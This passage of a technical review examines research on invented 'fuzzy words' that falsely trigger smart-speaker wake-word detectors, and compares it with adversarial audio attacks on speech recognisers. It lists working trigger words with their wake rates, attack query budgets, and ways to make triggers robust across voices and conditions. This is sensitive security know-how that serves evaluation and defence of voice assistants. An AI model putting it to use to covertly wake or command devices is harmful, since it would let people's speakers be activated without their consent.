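| AliGenie | "tiān māo jīng líng" | 322 | 2.37% | 85 | 58 | 179 |

The number of fuzzy words depends partly on the wake word, so AliGenie's detector is not necessarily six times as bad as the HomePod's, even though it has six times as many fuzzy words. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* gives the example of "Anne", which would cause more false triggers than "Anastasia" because it resembles the common word "and". Chen and colleagues attribute the HomePod's low count to the length of "Hey Siri" and the unusual sound of "Siri".

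The count also depends on how long the search ran and how many near-copies it kept. It includes every word equally, however often people say it. A detector that accepts one everyday word can therefore have a lower count than one that accepts 300 invented words, yet trigger falsely more often in a home.

### Near-copies in the AliGenie list

Of AliGenie's 322 entries, 182 have a dissimilarity that rounds to 0.00. One of them is the wake word itself, and another 41 differ from it only in their tones. All 41 woke the speaker on every play, so the detector seems to ignore tone. With four possible tones on each of four syllables, this weakness could produce up to 255 fuzzy words. The number of these on the list depends mainly on how many the search happened to play.

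Baidu's speaker was less tolerant of differences from its wake word. The 14 fuzzy words that differ from the wake word only in tone triggered it on 87 of 140 plays (62%).

Counting only words with a dissimilarity of at least 0.10 changes the order of the Chinese speakers.

| Speaker | All fuzzy words | Dissimilarity of 0.10 or more | Of these, 8–10 wakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliGenie | 322 | 13 | 6 |
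| Xiaomi | 108 | 18 | 16 |
| Tencent | 84 | 1 | 0 |
| Baidu | 63 | 16 | 0 |

AliGenie drops from first place to third. Ten of its 13 remaining words, and five of Xiaomi's 18, have high values only because the Chinese formula overrates a missing or added initial consonant. Without these, AliGenie has three words and Xiaomi has 13. The limit of 0.10 is arbitrary, but the total count is a poor guide to how many dissimilar words a detector accepts.

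The English lists also contain near-copies, although the formula often gives them high dissimilarity values. "Alexser", for example, has a dissimilarity of 0.30 from "Alexa", but the two sound almost the same in accents that drop a final R, including most in England. Chen and colleagues do not name the accent of their synthetic voice, so the Echo's mean dissimilarity of about 15% may overstate how different its fuzzy words sounded.

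### The fronts for Baidu and Xiaomi

The Pareto front shows how much the trigger rate falls as the words become more dissimilar. The chart shows the fronts for Baidu (B) and Xiaomi (X), computed from the published lists using the standard definition of dominance.

```
trigger rate
1.0 |                             X
0.9 |B                                X
0.8 |    B
0.7 |              B
0.6 |                   B
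0.5 |
0.4 |
0.3 |
0.2 |                              B
0.1 |
0.0 |
     +---------+---------+---------+-----
     0.00      0.10      0.20      0.30    dissimilarity
```

On Baidu's front, the trigger rate falls steadily as dissimilarity rises. Two words that differ from the wake word only in tone, "xiāo dù xiāo dù" and "xiào dù xiào dù", woke the speaker on nine of ten plays. "Xiōng dù xiōng dù", with a dissimilarity of 0.04, woke it on eight, "xiǎo dòng xiǎo dòng" (0.14) on seven, and "tiǎo dōu tiǎo dōu" (0.19) on six. The most dissimilar word, "xiǎo lǒng xiǎo lǒng" (0.30), woke it on only two. This suggests that the detector becomes less likely to accept a word as its pronunciation moves away from the wake word, so anyone looking for a trigger has to choose between reliability and dissimilarity.

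Along Xiaomi's front, the trigger rate hardly falls as dissimilarity increases. "Qiāng bāi dōng sè", with a dissimilarity of 0.29, differs from "xiǎo ài tóng xué" in every syllable but woke the speaker on all ten plays. "Qiǎo bāi dōng hè", at 0.33, woke it on nine. The detector therefore probably ignores many of the sounds that tell these words apart. The front ends where the search stopped finding triggers, which isn't necessarily where the detector starts to reject words.

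Ten plays per word are too few to separate neighbouring points on Baidu's front, and words that did well by luck are more likely to be on a front. Comparing all the words with a dissimilarity of at least 0.10 is more reliable. Baidu's 16 words woke the speaker on 55 of 160 plays (34%), while Xiaomi's 18 woke it on 163 of 180 (91%). The formula's problem with initial consonants doesn't explain the difference either. Without the five affected words, Xiaomi's most dissimilar word is "qiāo ē dū sè", which has a dissimilarity of 0.19 and woke the speaker on all ten plays. Baidu's best word at 0.19 woke its speaker on six of ten.

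The repeated syllables in Baidu's fuzzy words may explain part of the fall in trigger rate, since every change appears twice. A word with only one changed syllable might have triggered the detector more often at the same dissimilarity.

### Comparing fronts fairly

The area under a front can summarize it in a single number. The front's height at each level of dissimilarity is the highest trigger rate among words at least that dissimilar. For Xiaomi, this rate is 1.0 up to a dissimilarity of 0.29 and 0.9 from there to 0.33, so the area is 0.29 × 1.0 + 0.04 × 0.9, or about 0.33. A larger area means the search found triggers that were more dissimilar, more reliable or both.

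| Speaker | Front (dissimilarity, trigger rate) | Area |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandarin formula** | | |
| Xiaomi | (0.33, 0.9), (0.29, 1.0) | 0.33 |
| AliGenie | (0.29, 0.5), (0.26, 1.0) | 0.28 |
| Baidu | (0.30, 0.2), (0.19, 0.6), (0.14, 0.7), (0.04, 0.8), (0.00, 0.9) | 0.15 |
| Tencent | (0.15, 0.3), (0.08, 1.0) | 0.10 |
| **English formula** | | |
| Amazon Echo | (0.44, 0.6), (0.37, 1.0) | 0.41 |
| Amazon Echo Dot | (0.44, 0.1), (0.40, 1.0) | 0.40 |
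| Apple HomePod | (0.37, 1.0) | 0.37 |
| Google Nest Mini | (0.33, 0.5), (0.30, 1.0) | 0.32 |

The two halves of the table are not comparable because their formulas differ. Even within one language, a flaw in the formula can change the ranking. Without the words that have a missing or added initial consonant, AliGenie's area falls from 0.28 to 0.11, below Baidu's, and Xiaomi's falls to 0.19.

A fair comparison also needs the same number of plays per word and the same number of candidates for each speaker, because a longer search can only push the front outwards. The tester should then replay the words on and near each front and redraw the front from the new results. The Echo Dot's most dissimilar point, "ureqssr", is based on a single wake.

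Even a confirmed front includes only words the search could reach. "Hyper", which often woke an Echo Dot in tests by Mitev and colleagues, would probably lie well beyond the table's front for that device.

### The same words on two Amazon speakers

The Echo and Echo Dot share a wake word, so comparing their lists gives a rough check on the trigger rates. The lists have 55 spellings in common, and for 45 of these the two speakers' results differ by no more than two wakes in ten, which suggests that their detectors were similar.

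Six words, however, have very different results.

| Word | Wakes on the Echo | Wakes on the Echo Dot |
|---|---|---|
| ilekci | 1 | 10 |
| alexci | 1 | 10 |
| ileckca | 2 | 10 |
| erlexsa | 1 | 7 |
| ilexcer | 10 | 1 |
| ileksca | 10 | 2 |

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The detectors may differ on these words, but a fault in the test setup is also possible. "Ilekcer" triggered the Echo Dot on all ten plays and "ilexcer" on only one, although the two have the same published dissimilarity and probably sound alike. Playing both words again on both speakers would help find the cause.

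### The listening test

Chen and colleagues recruited 33 volunteers, 28 men and five women, to find out whether people also hear the fuzzy words as different. For each speaker, the volunteers listened to the 20 words with the highest dissimilarity, three times each. They rated how different each word sounded from the wake word on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 5 (very dissimilar).

The average rating was above 3 for most of the speakers' words. Xiaomi's words scored above 4 and the Echo's about 3. The volunteers also rated how common each word was in daily life, and they tended to rate the words that sounded most different as the least common. For some words, the ratings varied widely between listeners.

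Chen and colleagues conclude that words with high dissimilarity also sound different to people. The ratings support this for the extreme cases, but the volunteers heard only 160 of the 965 words and didn't hear the many close ones, so the test cannot show how well the formula predicts what people hear across the whole list. The test also included no unrelated words for comparison, which makes a score of 3 hard to interpret.

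The volunteers knew the wake word and were listening for differences from it, but someone who hears "ileksa" from a television in the next room may take it for "Alexa". *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* found that "hey sirr e", one of the words in the listening test, differed from "Hey Siri" mainly in its pauses.

A better test would mix fuzzy words with genuine wake words and unrelated words, and have listeners press a button whenever they heard the wake word. Researchers could then directly compare the share of fuzzy words that people accept with the share that the detector accepts.

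### Changes in volume, speed, noise and voice

Chen and colleagues also replayed the fuzzy words, changing one playback condition at a time. The table shows the average trigger rate of the words that originally woke each speaker on at least eight of ten plays. "Slower" and "faster" mean speed settings of 100 and 200 instead of 150.

| Speaker | Baseline | Half volume | Slower | Faster | Higher noise | Female voice |
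|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Nest Mini | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Xiaomi | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.87 | – |
| Tencent | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.84 | – |
| AliGenie | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.66 | – |
| Baidu | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.83 | – |
| Amazon Echo | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Amazon Echo Dot | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
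| Apple HomePod | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.54 | – |

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that words with a high trigger rate mostly keep it when conditions change holds for the Nest Mini and largely for the Chinese smart speakers, but not for the other three devices. The Echo Dot's average trigger rate fell from 0.96 to 0.11 at the higher noise level, and the HomePod's fell from 0.94 to 0.03 when the speech was slower.

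Chen and colleagues call a volume setting of 1.0 the original, but their speed and noise results start from the values at 2.0, so the table uses those as its baseline. These baseline values seem to come from the search itself. For example, the nine Echo words with one to three wakes have an average published trigger rate of 0.17, exactly the same as that group's baseline in the volume test. The Nest Mini's fall from 0.96 to 0.91 with a female voice may therefore come from the selection of high-scoring words rather than from the voice. The largest falls are much too big to have this cause.

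Chen and colleagues also do not report how often the genuine wake word worked under the same conditions, so the Echo Dot may have become harder to wake with any word. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* shows that noise can have this effect. It tested genuine wake words in white noise and found that three assistants responded reliably when the speech was at least 15 decibels louder than the noise. When the difference was only 5 decibels, Google's assistant responded to 70% of the wake words, Siri to 20% and Samsung's Bixby to none.

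The noise levels in the two studies are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues say speech was about 40 decibels louder than the noise at their lower noise setting, 0.02, and about 30 decibels louder at the higher one, 0.04. But if the setting controls the noise's amplitude, doubling it should reduce the difference by only 6 decibels.

The HomePod's results suggest that its fuzzy words depend heavily on how the search played them. The search used one voice at one speed and one volume, so it selected words that worked under those conditions. A tester who wants triggers that work more widely should vary the voice, speed and volume across each candidate's ten plays, so that the trigger rate is an average over several conditions.

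A word with a low trigger rate under one set of conditions can still be a risk under others. Baidu's words with one to three wakes had an average trigger rate of 0.22 at the baseline volume but 0.73 at half that setting. The average for Xiaomi's words with four to seven wakes rose from 0.55 to 0.91 at the higher noise level.

### Human speakers

Siegert ran the only sizeable test with human voices, using phrases from the searches by Schönherr and colleagues rather than evolved words. He collected the recordings through an online survey and kept those of 76 of the 251 participants. He played each recording twice to a third-generation Echo Dot from about a metre away and watched its light with a webcam.

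Under 3% of the recordings woke the device, but these came from 54 of the 76 speakers rather than from a few unusual voices. Of those 54, 29 had one or two successful recordings and 25 had between three and eight.

Siegert looked for differences between these groups and the 22 speakers who had no success. Age, sex, first language, loudness, background noise and speaking speed did not explain the results, although speed had mattered a lot for the synthetic voice on Apple's and Amazon's speakers. Intonation was the clearest difference. The pitch rose in recordings of "collects" that woke the device and fell in those that didn't. For "gecko", the pitch varied much less in the recordings that failed.

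The 3% figure has no direct baseline, because Siegert did not replay the synthetic versions on the same Echo Dot. Some of the phrases may have been unreliable triggers in any voice. The volunteers also recorded each phrase on its own, so the test does not show how the device responds to the same words in the middle of a conversation.

No published study appears to have asked people to say the invented words from the evolutionary search. Changing only the synthetic voice from male to female lowered the average trigger rate for the Echo's most reliable words from 0.96 to 0.65, so a person's voice could well lower it further. These words are therefore better evidence of how recorded or synthetic speech can wake a speaker than of how often people will do so by accident.

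### Retests on newer devices

The speakers in these studies date from 2021 or earlier, and their makers may have replaced the detectors since. The closest thing to a retest is *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, from December 2023. It describes its words as the product of a genetic algorithm, but the nine for Alexa, Google and Siri are spelled exactly like words in the lists by Chen and colleagues.

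Seven of the nine words woke their device on every play, and the other two on 80% of plays. Eight of the nine rates equal those Chen and colleagues published two years earlier. The exception, "ilexsur", fell from 100% to 80% on the Echo. These triggers therefore seem to have still worked in 2023. However, the survey lists only its most effective words and omits the device models, the software versions and the number of plays.

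No published study appears to have replayed the lists on a device released in 2025 or 2026. The false triggers reported by Saraswat and colleagues in 2026 come from a commercial assistant's own data and do not show whether the older words still trigger detectors.

Both the hardware and the wake words are changing. In *Google Home Speaker Review*, Pero (2026) describes Google's first new smart speaker in six years, so the Nest Mini results come from an older generation. In *Hey Google remains readers' favorite wake word*, Walker (2026) reports that Google is making "Hey Gemini" the preferred phrase on Android XR, its system for smart glasses and headsets, although the old phrase will still work. The published lists contain no fuzzy words for "Hey Gemini".

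Retesting all 130 published words on a current Echo Dot, ten times each at ten seconds per play, would take one tester under four hours.

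## How these searches relate to adversarial audio

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while a person notices little or no change. Researchers first studied such examples in images and later in sound. In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018) imagine a television advertisement with faint added noise that makes Alexa order 100 pairs of headphones. A wake-word search also looks for sounds that machines and people hear differently, but it works in almost the opposite direction.

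### Two opposite problems

The usual attack starts from a harmless recording and looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong output. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, treat this as an optimisation problem. In simplified notation, it is

minimise *D*(*x*, *x*₀) subject to *f*(*x*) = *t*

Here *x*₀ is the original recording, *x* is the altered one, *f*(*x*) is the model's output and *t* is the output the attacker wants. *D* is the distance between the two recordings, usually computed from the differences between their samples. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong output.

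The wake-word search keeps the output fixed and makes the distance as large as possible:

maximise *D*(*x*, *w*) subject to *R*(*x*) ≥ *r*

Here *w* is the wake word, *R*(*x*) is the candidate's trigger rate and *r* is the lowest rate the tester will accept. *D* is now the dissimilarity in pronunciation. Solving the problem for *r* = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0 would give the points of the Pareto front. Chen and colleagues looked for these points in a single search.

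An adversarial example shows that a model is too sensitive, because a change that people barely hear alters its output. A fuzzy word shows the opposite weakness, because the detector's output stays the same despite a difference that people hear clearly. Xiaomi's speaker, for example, woke to words that differ from its wake word in every syllable. A detector can have both weaknesses, so testing for one reveals little about the other.

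Both problems depend on a distance measure that matches human hearing. If the measure underrates an audible change, the attacker's recording sounds wrong, and if it overrates a difference from the wake word, the tester gets near-copies of the word.

### What the earlier attacks changed

Some attacks on speech systems resemble the wake-word search in that they start from a genuine command and move away from what people recognise. Vaidya and colleagues made the phrase "cocaine noodles" known in 2015. It consists of ordinary words, but their main method was different. According to Chen and colleagues, it distorts the acoustic features of a spoken command, such as "OK Google", until people hear only electronic-sounding noise but the assistant still recognises the command. Carlini and colleagues developed the idea further in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), with attacks that used knowledge of the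 model and attacks that did not. The attacks in both studies distort the sound of the right words, whereas FakeWake changes the words.

Listeners can tell that something odd is playing when they hear a distorted command. Taori and colleagues give this as their reason for starting from a harmless recording instead. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava had already done so in *Did you hear that?* (2018), where a genetic algorithm added noise to recordings of single words until a small classifier recognised a different word. The classifier could recognise at most 50 words, so it is more similar to a wake-word detector than a full speech recogniser is. Taori and colleagues put the success rate of this attack at 87%.

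Their own target, the open-source recogniser DeepSpeech, was harder because it can transcribe any phrase and so has millions of possible outputs. They took 100 recordings and gave each a random two-word target phrase. A genetic algorithm added noise until the transcript was within two edits of the target phrase, and a second method then refined the noise. Within 3,000 generations, DeepSpeech transcribed 35% of the recordings as exactly their target phrases.

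The altered recordings were on average 94.6% similar to the originals, measured by the correlation between their waveforms. This figure makes the noise seem fainter than it was. If the noise was unrelated to the speech, a correlation of 0.946 means the noise was only about 9 decibels quieter than the speech. Taori and colleagues restricted the noise to high frequencies, which people hear less well, but report no listening test.

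Their 89.25% similarity between transcripts and targets is also generous, because they divided the number of edits by the length of the original transcript. The final transcripts were on average 2.3 edits from the target, which would be a similarity of 77% for a ten-character target.

The table compares these attacks with three others discussed in this section: the attack in *Adversarial Music* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2019); Occam, the decision-only method of Zheng and colleagues; and the invented phrases in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*.

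| Work | Starting sound | Constraint | Access | Error caused | Through the air? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaidya and colleagues (2015) | Spoken command | People should not understand it | No access to the model | Hidden command accepted | Yes |
| Carlini and colleagues (2016) | Spoken command | People should not understand it | With and without the model | Hidden command accepted | Some sounds |
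| Alzantot and colleagues (2018) | Recording of another word | Little added noise | Scores | Wrong word recognised | No |
| Taori and colleagues (2018) | Recorded sentence | Little added noise | Scores | Chosen phrase transcribed | No |
| *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018) | "Hey Google" and commands | Only meaningless words | Transcripts and responses | Nonsense accepted as a command | Yes |
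| Li and colleagues (2019) | Synthetic guitar notes | Must still sound like music | Imitation of the detector | Wake word missed | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues (2021), Occam | Synthetic command | As close as possible to a harmless recording | Decisions only | Chosen command transcribed | No |
| Chen and colleagues (2021) | Wake word, similar and random words | As unlike the wake word as possible | Decisions only | False trigger | Yes |

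The entry for Vaidya and colleagues is based on the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which classifies their attack as black-box and physical. The last column for *Hidden Voice Commands* is based on *Adversarial Music*, which states that most of the sounds could not be played through the air.

### Missed wake words in *Adversarial Music*

*Adversarial Music* is the only waveform attack in the table aimed specifically at a wake-word detector, but it causes missed wake words rather than false triggers. Li and colleagues built an imitation of Alexa's detector from Amazon's published descriptions and used it to compute guitar-like music that made the detector miss "Alexa". When they played the music near a real Echo while people said the wake word, the Echo's recall (the share of wake words it detected) fell from 92% to 10%.

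The Echo responded to at most three of ten wake words while the computed music played. With ordinary guitar music at the same distance and volume, it responded to at least nine of ten in every arrangement, so loud music alone does not explain the drop.

The published precision, the share of detections that were correct, also fell, from 93% to 11%. If the Echo detects 10 of 100 spoken wake words, a precision of 11% implies about 81 false positives. But Li and colleagues write that false positives were relatively uncommon, which cannot be true if the precision is right. The study is therefore good evidence that sound can suppress a wake word, but it doesn't provide evidence that sound can imitate one.

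The result also shows that an attack computed on an imitation of the detector can work on the real device. Li and colleagues call their approach "gray-box" because they knew the general design of Amazon's detector. A tester who didn't know the design and could see only whether the device woke would have to search on the device itself.

### Why waveform search is hard with decision-only access

A five-second recording at 16,000 samples a second contains 80,000 numbers, far more than it takes to represent a word. A program that can see the model's score can estimate the gradient by changing one sample at a time and measuring how the score changes, but Taori and colleagues point out that this takes 80,000 queries per estimate. They instead changed only 100 randomly chosen samples in each generation.

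With decision-only access, even this shortcut fails, because changing one sample almost never changes the decision. Zheng and colleagues express the difficulty by giving every sound a cost:

cost of *x* = *D*(*x*, *x*₀) if *f*(*x*) = *t*, and infinity otherwise

Nearly all sounds near the harmless original have the same infinite loss, so a search that starts there can't use small changes to find which direction is better.

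Occam avoids this flat region by starting from a synthetic recording of the target command, which the recogniser already accepts. It then moves towards the harmless recording and keeps a change only if the recogniser still returns the command. The wake-word search also starts from an accepted sound and moves away from it, but it can move towards any sound that people would hear as different, whereas Occam moves towards one particular recording.

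Zheng and colleagues also divided the long list of samples into groups and worked on one group at a time. Their method, Occam, succeeded in every attack on the commercial services they tested, including Google's and Microsoft's. The added noise was on average about 14 decibels quieter than the original recording, but each attack on a speech recogniser took around 30,000 queries.

Those queries were audio files sent to online services. On a smart speaker, at three seconds per play, 30,000 queries would take 25 hours, and playing each sound ten times would take more than ten days. Repeated plays would be necessary because a speaker's decision varies near its threshold. Occam finds the boundary between accepted and rejected sounds by starting with one of each and repeatedly halving the distance between them, so a single wrong answer would send all the later steps into the wrong half.

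Playing the sound in a room adds another problem, because the loudspeaker, the echoes and the microphone all change the waveform, and can change it more than the search did. When Li and colleagues left simulated room echoes out of their calculations, the music stopped working on the real Echo. In *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*, phrases that worked as audio files worked again when the researchers repeated the test, but phrases that had worked through the air did not always work a second time.

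### What a search over words avoids

The FakeWake search for "Alexa" fills only seven slots per candidate. Its smallest step is to change one letter, which often changes a whole phoneme. A phoneme that lasts a tenth of a second covers 1,600 samples, so changing one letter can have the same effect as many coordinated changes to the waveform.

Every pronounceable candidate is speech, and makers design detectors to recognise speech from different distances and in different rooms. An echo should obscure a difference between two vowels less than it obscures a faint pattern of noise. The search does not depend on this assumption. It plays every candidate through the air from the start, so a candidate that works only as an audio file never gets a high trigger rate.

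However, a word search leaves out most possible sounds. It cannot find the car horn that woke a speaker set to "Alexa", or music with hidden changes. A detector that rejects every invented word may still accept an altered recording, so a word search cannot show that a device resists adversarial audio in general.

Research on attacks has also moved some way towards words. *ALIF* (2024) uses linguistic features to reduce the cost of attacking commercial speech services. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that changes a numerical representation of the speech and rebuilds the recording with a vocoder, a program that turns such representations into sound. The attack runs entirely on a public model and relies on the result also working on the target, so it sends the target no queries. Both approaches keep the search closer to plausible speech than changing individual audio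 samples would.

### Queries and success rates since 2018

The number of queries has fallen sharply since 2018, although the attacks differ too much for a direct ranking.

| Attack | Target | Access | Queries per sound | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues (2018) | DeepSpeech | Scores | About 300,000 | 35% |
| Zheng and colleagues (2021), Occam | Online speech recognisers | Decisions only | About 30,000 | 100% |
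| Zheng and colleagues (2021), NI-Occam | Five voice assistants, through the air | None | 0 | 52% |
| *PhantomSound* (2023), untargeted | Speech-to-text services | Decisions only | About 300 | – |
| *PhantomSound*, targeted | Speech-to-text services | Decisions only | About 1,500 | – |
| *MixedTruth* (2026) | Detector of synthetic audio | Decisions only | 5,000 | 9.75% |

The first figure is an estimate by Zheng and colleagues. It fits 3,000 generations of about 100 queries each.

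*PhantomSound* reports that its attacks also worked over the air on five commercial devices. Its targeted figure matters most for false triggers, because the device has to give one particular answer. The paper reports reductions of 93.1% for untargeted attacks and 65.5% for targeted attacks, compared with earlier attacks. If these percentages refer to queries, both imply the same earlier total of about 4,350, so the untargeted reduction is probably larger because it compares an easy task with a harder one. In 2024, *ALIF* still reported that one successful sound usually took about 1,500 queries.

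At *PhantomSound*'s pace of about one query a second, 1,500 queries take 25 minutes. A tester who plays each sound ten times at three seconds per play would need 12.5 hours. FakeWake could test 1,500 candidates in the same time, but would probably find many triggers instead of refining one.

*MixedTruth*, from October 2026, tests an attack on a model that decides whether the speech and the background in a recording are real or synthetic, rather than on a wake-word detector. The attack, HopSkipJump, is a general method that needs only the model's decisions. With 100 queries, nearly every altered recording produced the intended wrong answer, but only 0.13% also met the study's conditions for a valid attack, which include keeping the spoken content and the speaker's identity. With 5,000 queries, that share rose to 9.75%.

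The gap between those results matters when interpreting a success rate, because an attack can easily fool a model by ruining the recording. The rate means little unless the sound also meets the condition that made the task hard.

The success of attacks played through the air has improved less clearly. NI-Occam, a second method by Zheng and colleagues, blends features of a spoken command into music using an open-source recogniser, and never queries the target. On average, 52% of its sounds worked on Siri, Cortana, Google Assistant, iFlytek's assistant and the Amazon Echo. Volunteers recognised the command in only 6.4% of the sounds after one hearing.

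A newer success rate for decision-only attacks played over the air is hard to find. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) assumes full access to the model. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), which covers speaker verification (checking who is talking), distinguishes sounds fed directly into the system from those that pass through a room. A later revision of *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) covers studies published up to March 2026. It concludes that small adversarial changes work when the attacker has full access but often fail when played through a loudspeaker.

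*ALIF* reports that retuning a model shifts its decision boundary and makes earlier adversarial sounds ineffective. Wake-word detectors may change more slowly. Li and colleagues, citing a 2019 talk about Alexa, write that makers update them much less often than cloud recognisers. That could help explain why some FakeWake words apparently still worked two years later.

### Are fuzzy words adversarial examples?

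Chen and colleagues say fuzzy words are not adversarial audio, because they are "natural audio samples" without carefully crafted noise. "Ilebser", their most dissimilar word for the Echo, woke the speaker on seven of ten plays. But it is not an English word, a synthetic voice spoke it, and a program selected it because of how the device responded. It is natural only in the sense that it contains no added noise and a person could pronounce it. "Natural" describes "a letter" much better, since an actor said it in *Game of Thrones*.

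*Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*, by contrast, calls its invented phrases adversarial commands. The researchers replaced consonants in "Hey Google" to make rhymes such as "tay gootle" and discarded any real words. They then asked people to write down what they heard in 12 of the sounds that triggered the assistant. None of the 17 people who gave valid answers reported hearing "Hey Google".

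These phrases are limited evidence about wake-word detectors, because the study demonstrates a false trigger for only one of the 15. The tests with audio files used a version of the assistant that starts at the press of a key, so the 15 successful phrases fooled Google's speech recogniser, which transcribed them as "hey Google", but did not have to pass the detector. Only the tests through the air required a wake word, and all four successes there began with the same phrase, "tay dooble". Other phrases may have woken the assistant even though the nonsense command after them failed.

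Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that "Ilebser" is not an adversarial example under the strict definition, but their reason, that the audio is natural, is irrelevant. An adversarial example needs a harmless original that sounds almost the same and gets a different output, and "Ilebser" has no such original. The search started partly from "Alexa", but "Alexa" gets the same output, and the search was designed to increase the difference between the two words.

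Some people use the term more broadly, for any input constructed to make a model fail. "Ilebser" fits that definition, and FakeWake's threat model supports this reading because it describes an attacker who hides fuzzy words in innocent-sounding music or videos. "A letter" would not fit when an actor happens to say it, although the detector makes the same kind of mistake.

For a tester, the origin of a sound matters more than what it is called. An altered recording shows what can trigger a detector through a loudspeaker, but a person may not be able to say anything equivalent. Testers should therefore count altered recordings separately from invented words and ordinary phrases.

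## Finding what the detector relies on, and retraining it

A list of words that falsely trigger a detector does not show which sounds in those words are responsible. Chen and colleagues used their lists to look for these sounds, and then tried to repair a detector. They had no access to the models inside the smart speakers, so they analysed a stand-in model for each speaker and retrained an open-source detector.

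### Training a stand-in model

The stand-in model takes a word's pronunciation and predicts whether the word will wake the speaker. Chen and colleagues trained it with the fuzzy words as positive examples and words that had not woken the speaker as negative ones. Its input represents each consonant or vowel as two numbers, chosen so that similar sounds have similar numbers. For Mandarin, these numbers come from the DIMSIM embedding. For English, the team placed the phonemes on a plane so that the distances between them matched PanPhon's differences between phonemes as closely as possible.

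The model consists of boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts words through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a number for the fourth sound is above 0.3. Boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier trees. The trees' combined output is the model's confidence that the word is a fuzzy word.

In tenfold cross-validation, which tests the model on each tenth of the words after training it on the rest, accuracy ranged from 85.68% for the Amazon Echo to 94.52% for Baidu. These figures are hard to judge because Chen and colleagues do not report how many rejected words they used. If 90% of the words were rejected, a model that always predicted "rejected" would be 90% accurate. Many fuzzy words are also respellings that sound alike, such as "ileksa" and "ileqsa", so the model can be tested on a word that is nearly identical to one in its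 training set.

Chen and colleagues also found that the model's confidence separated fuzzy words from rejected ones much better than edit distance did. The comparison favours the model because they trained it on the speakers' decisions, which edit distance does not use. The result does not contradict Schönherr and colleagues' finding that ranking a dictionary by distance finds many triggers. The evolutionary search had already concentrated on words near the wake word, where small differences in distance do little to separate fuzzy words from rejected ones.

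### Dividing a prediction among the sounds

To find out which sounds mattered, Chen and colleagues computed SHAP values. These divide the difference between the model's prediction for one word and its average prediction among the word's features:

prediction = average prediction + the sum of the features' SHAP values

A feature's SHAP value is the average change in the prediction when that feature becomes known, across all possible orders of revealing the features. For example, suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to words with both K and S and 0.1 to all others. Starting from a word with neither, adding K changes nothing, and then adding S raises the score by 0.8. If S is added first, adding K raises the score by 0.8 instead. Each sound therefore has a SHAP value of 0.4, the average of 0 and 0.8.

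For each fuzzy word, Chen and colleagues kept the sounds with the largest positive values until those values made up 80% of the positive total. They called these sounds "decisive factors". In their example, "ileksa", the values are 2.7 for K, 2.7 for the final A, 2.6 for S and 0.5 for the other three sounds together, which total 8.5. K and the final A add up to 5.4, which is below the 80% mark of 6.8. Adding S brings the sum to 8.0, so these three sounds are decisive.

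Across all fuzzy words, the decisive sounds were concentrated in a short part of the wake word. For "Alexa" it was "ks", for Xiaomi's "xiǎo ài tóng xué" it was "ai", and for AliGenie's "tiān māo jīng líng" it was "ian". Chen and colleagues conclude that a detector relying on fewer sounds accepts more fuzzy words, because a search can change all the other sounds. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from eight speakers and from counts that depend partly on how the search ran.

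### Checking the explanation against the lists

SHAP values explain the stand-in model's predictions, which may differ from the speaker's decisions. They also don't show whether a sound is necessary. In the example with K and S, both sounds had to be present, but a model in which each sound separately added 0.4 would give the same SHAP values.

The search can also bias the stand-in model. Candidates descended from "Alexa" inherit its sounds, so a sound can be common among the fuzzy words because the search seldom changed it. The most direct way to test whether the detector relies on a sound is to change only that sound and play both words to the speaker. The published lists contain some pairs that differ by only one sound.

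For AliGenie, they partly support the explanation. Changing "tiān" to "tān" removes "ian", and the speaker woke on only three of ten plays. With "māo" changed to "lāo", or "líng" to "míng", it still woke on all ten. But "sān māo jīng líng" and "tí māo jīng líng" also lack "ian", and both woke the speaker every time. The detector evidently responds to "ian", but whether a word without it succeeds depends on what replaces it.

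The evidence for Xiaomi is weaker. Of its 108 fuzzy words, 71 have "ai" in the second syllable and 37 do not. The "ai" does not appear to be essential, because 26 of the 37 words without it (70%) woke the speaker on at least eight of ten plays, compared with 53 of the 71 with it (75%). Most of the 37 have "an" or "a" instead, so the detector may be responding to a vowel that all three share.

In English, "ilebser" often woke the Echo although it has no K sound. Chen and colleagues suggest making new fuzzy words by keeping the decisive sounds and changing the rest. They don't report testing such words alongside others that change only the decisive sounds, which would have been a good check on the explanation.

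A stand-in model is therefore useful for choosing what to test next. It can show which sounds tended to separate accepted words from rejected ones in one voice and one search, but not how the detector works internally or how it treats words unlike those in the search.

### Sending suspicious sounds to a stronger model

Chen and colleagues' first proposed remedy is to screen incoming sound for decisive parts. Sound with none would go to the normal detector, and sound with at least one would go to a larger speech recogniser. The table shows the share of fuzzy words that contain at least one of the most decisive parts.

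| Speaker | Top part | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo | 85.6% | 89.9% | 90.7% |
| Amazon Echo Dot | 83.7% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Google Nest Mini | 90.7% | 90.7% | 100% |
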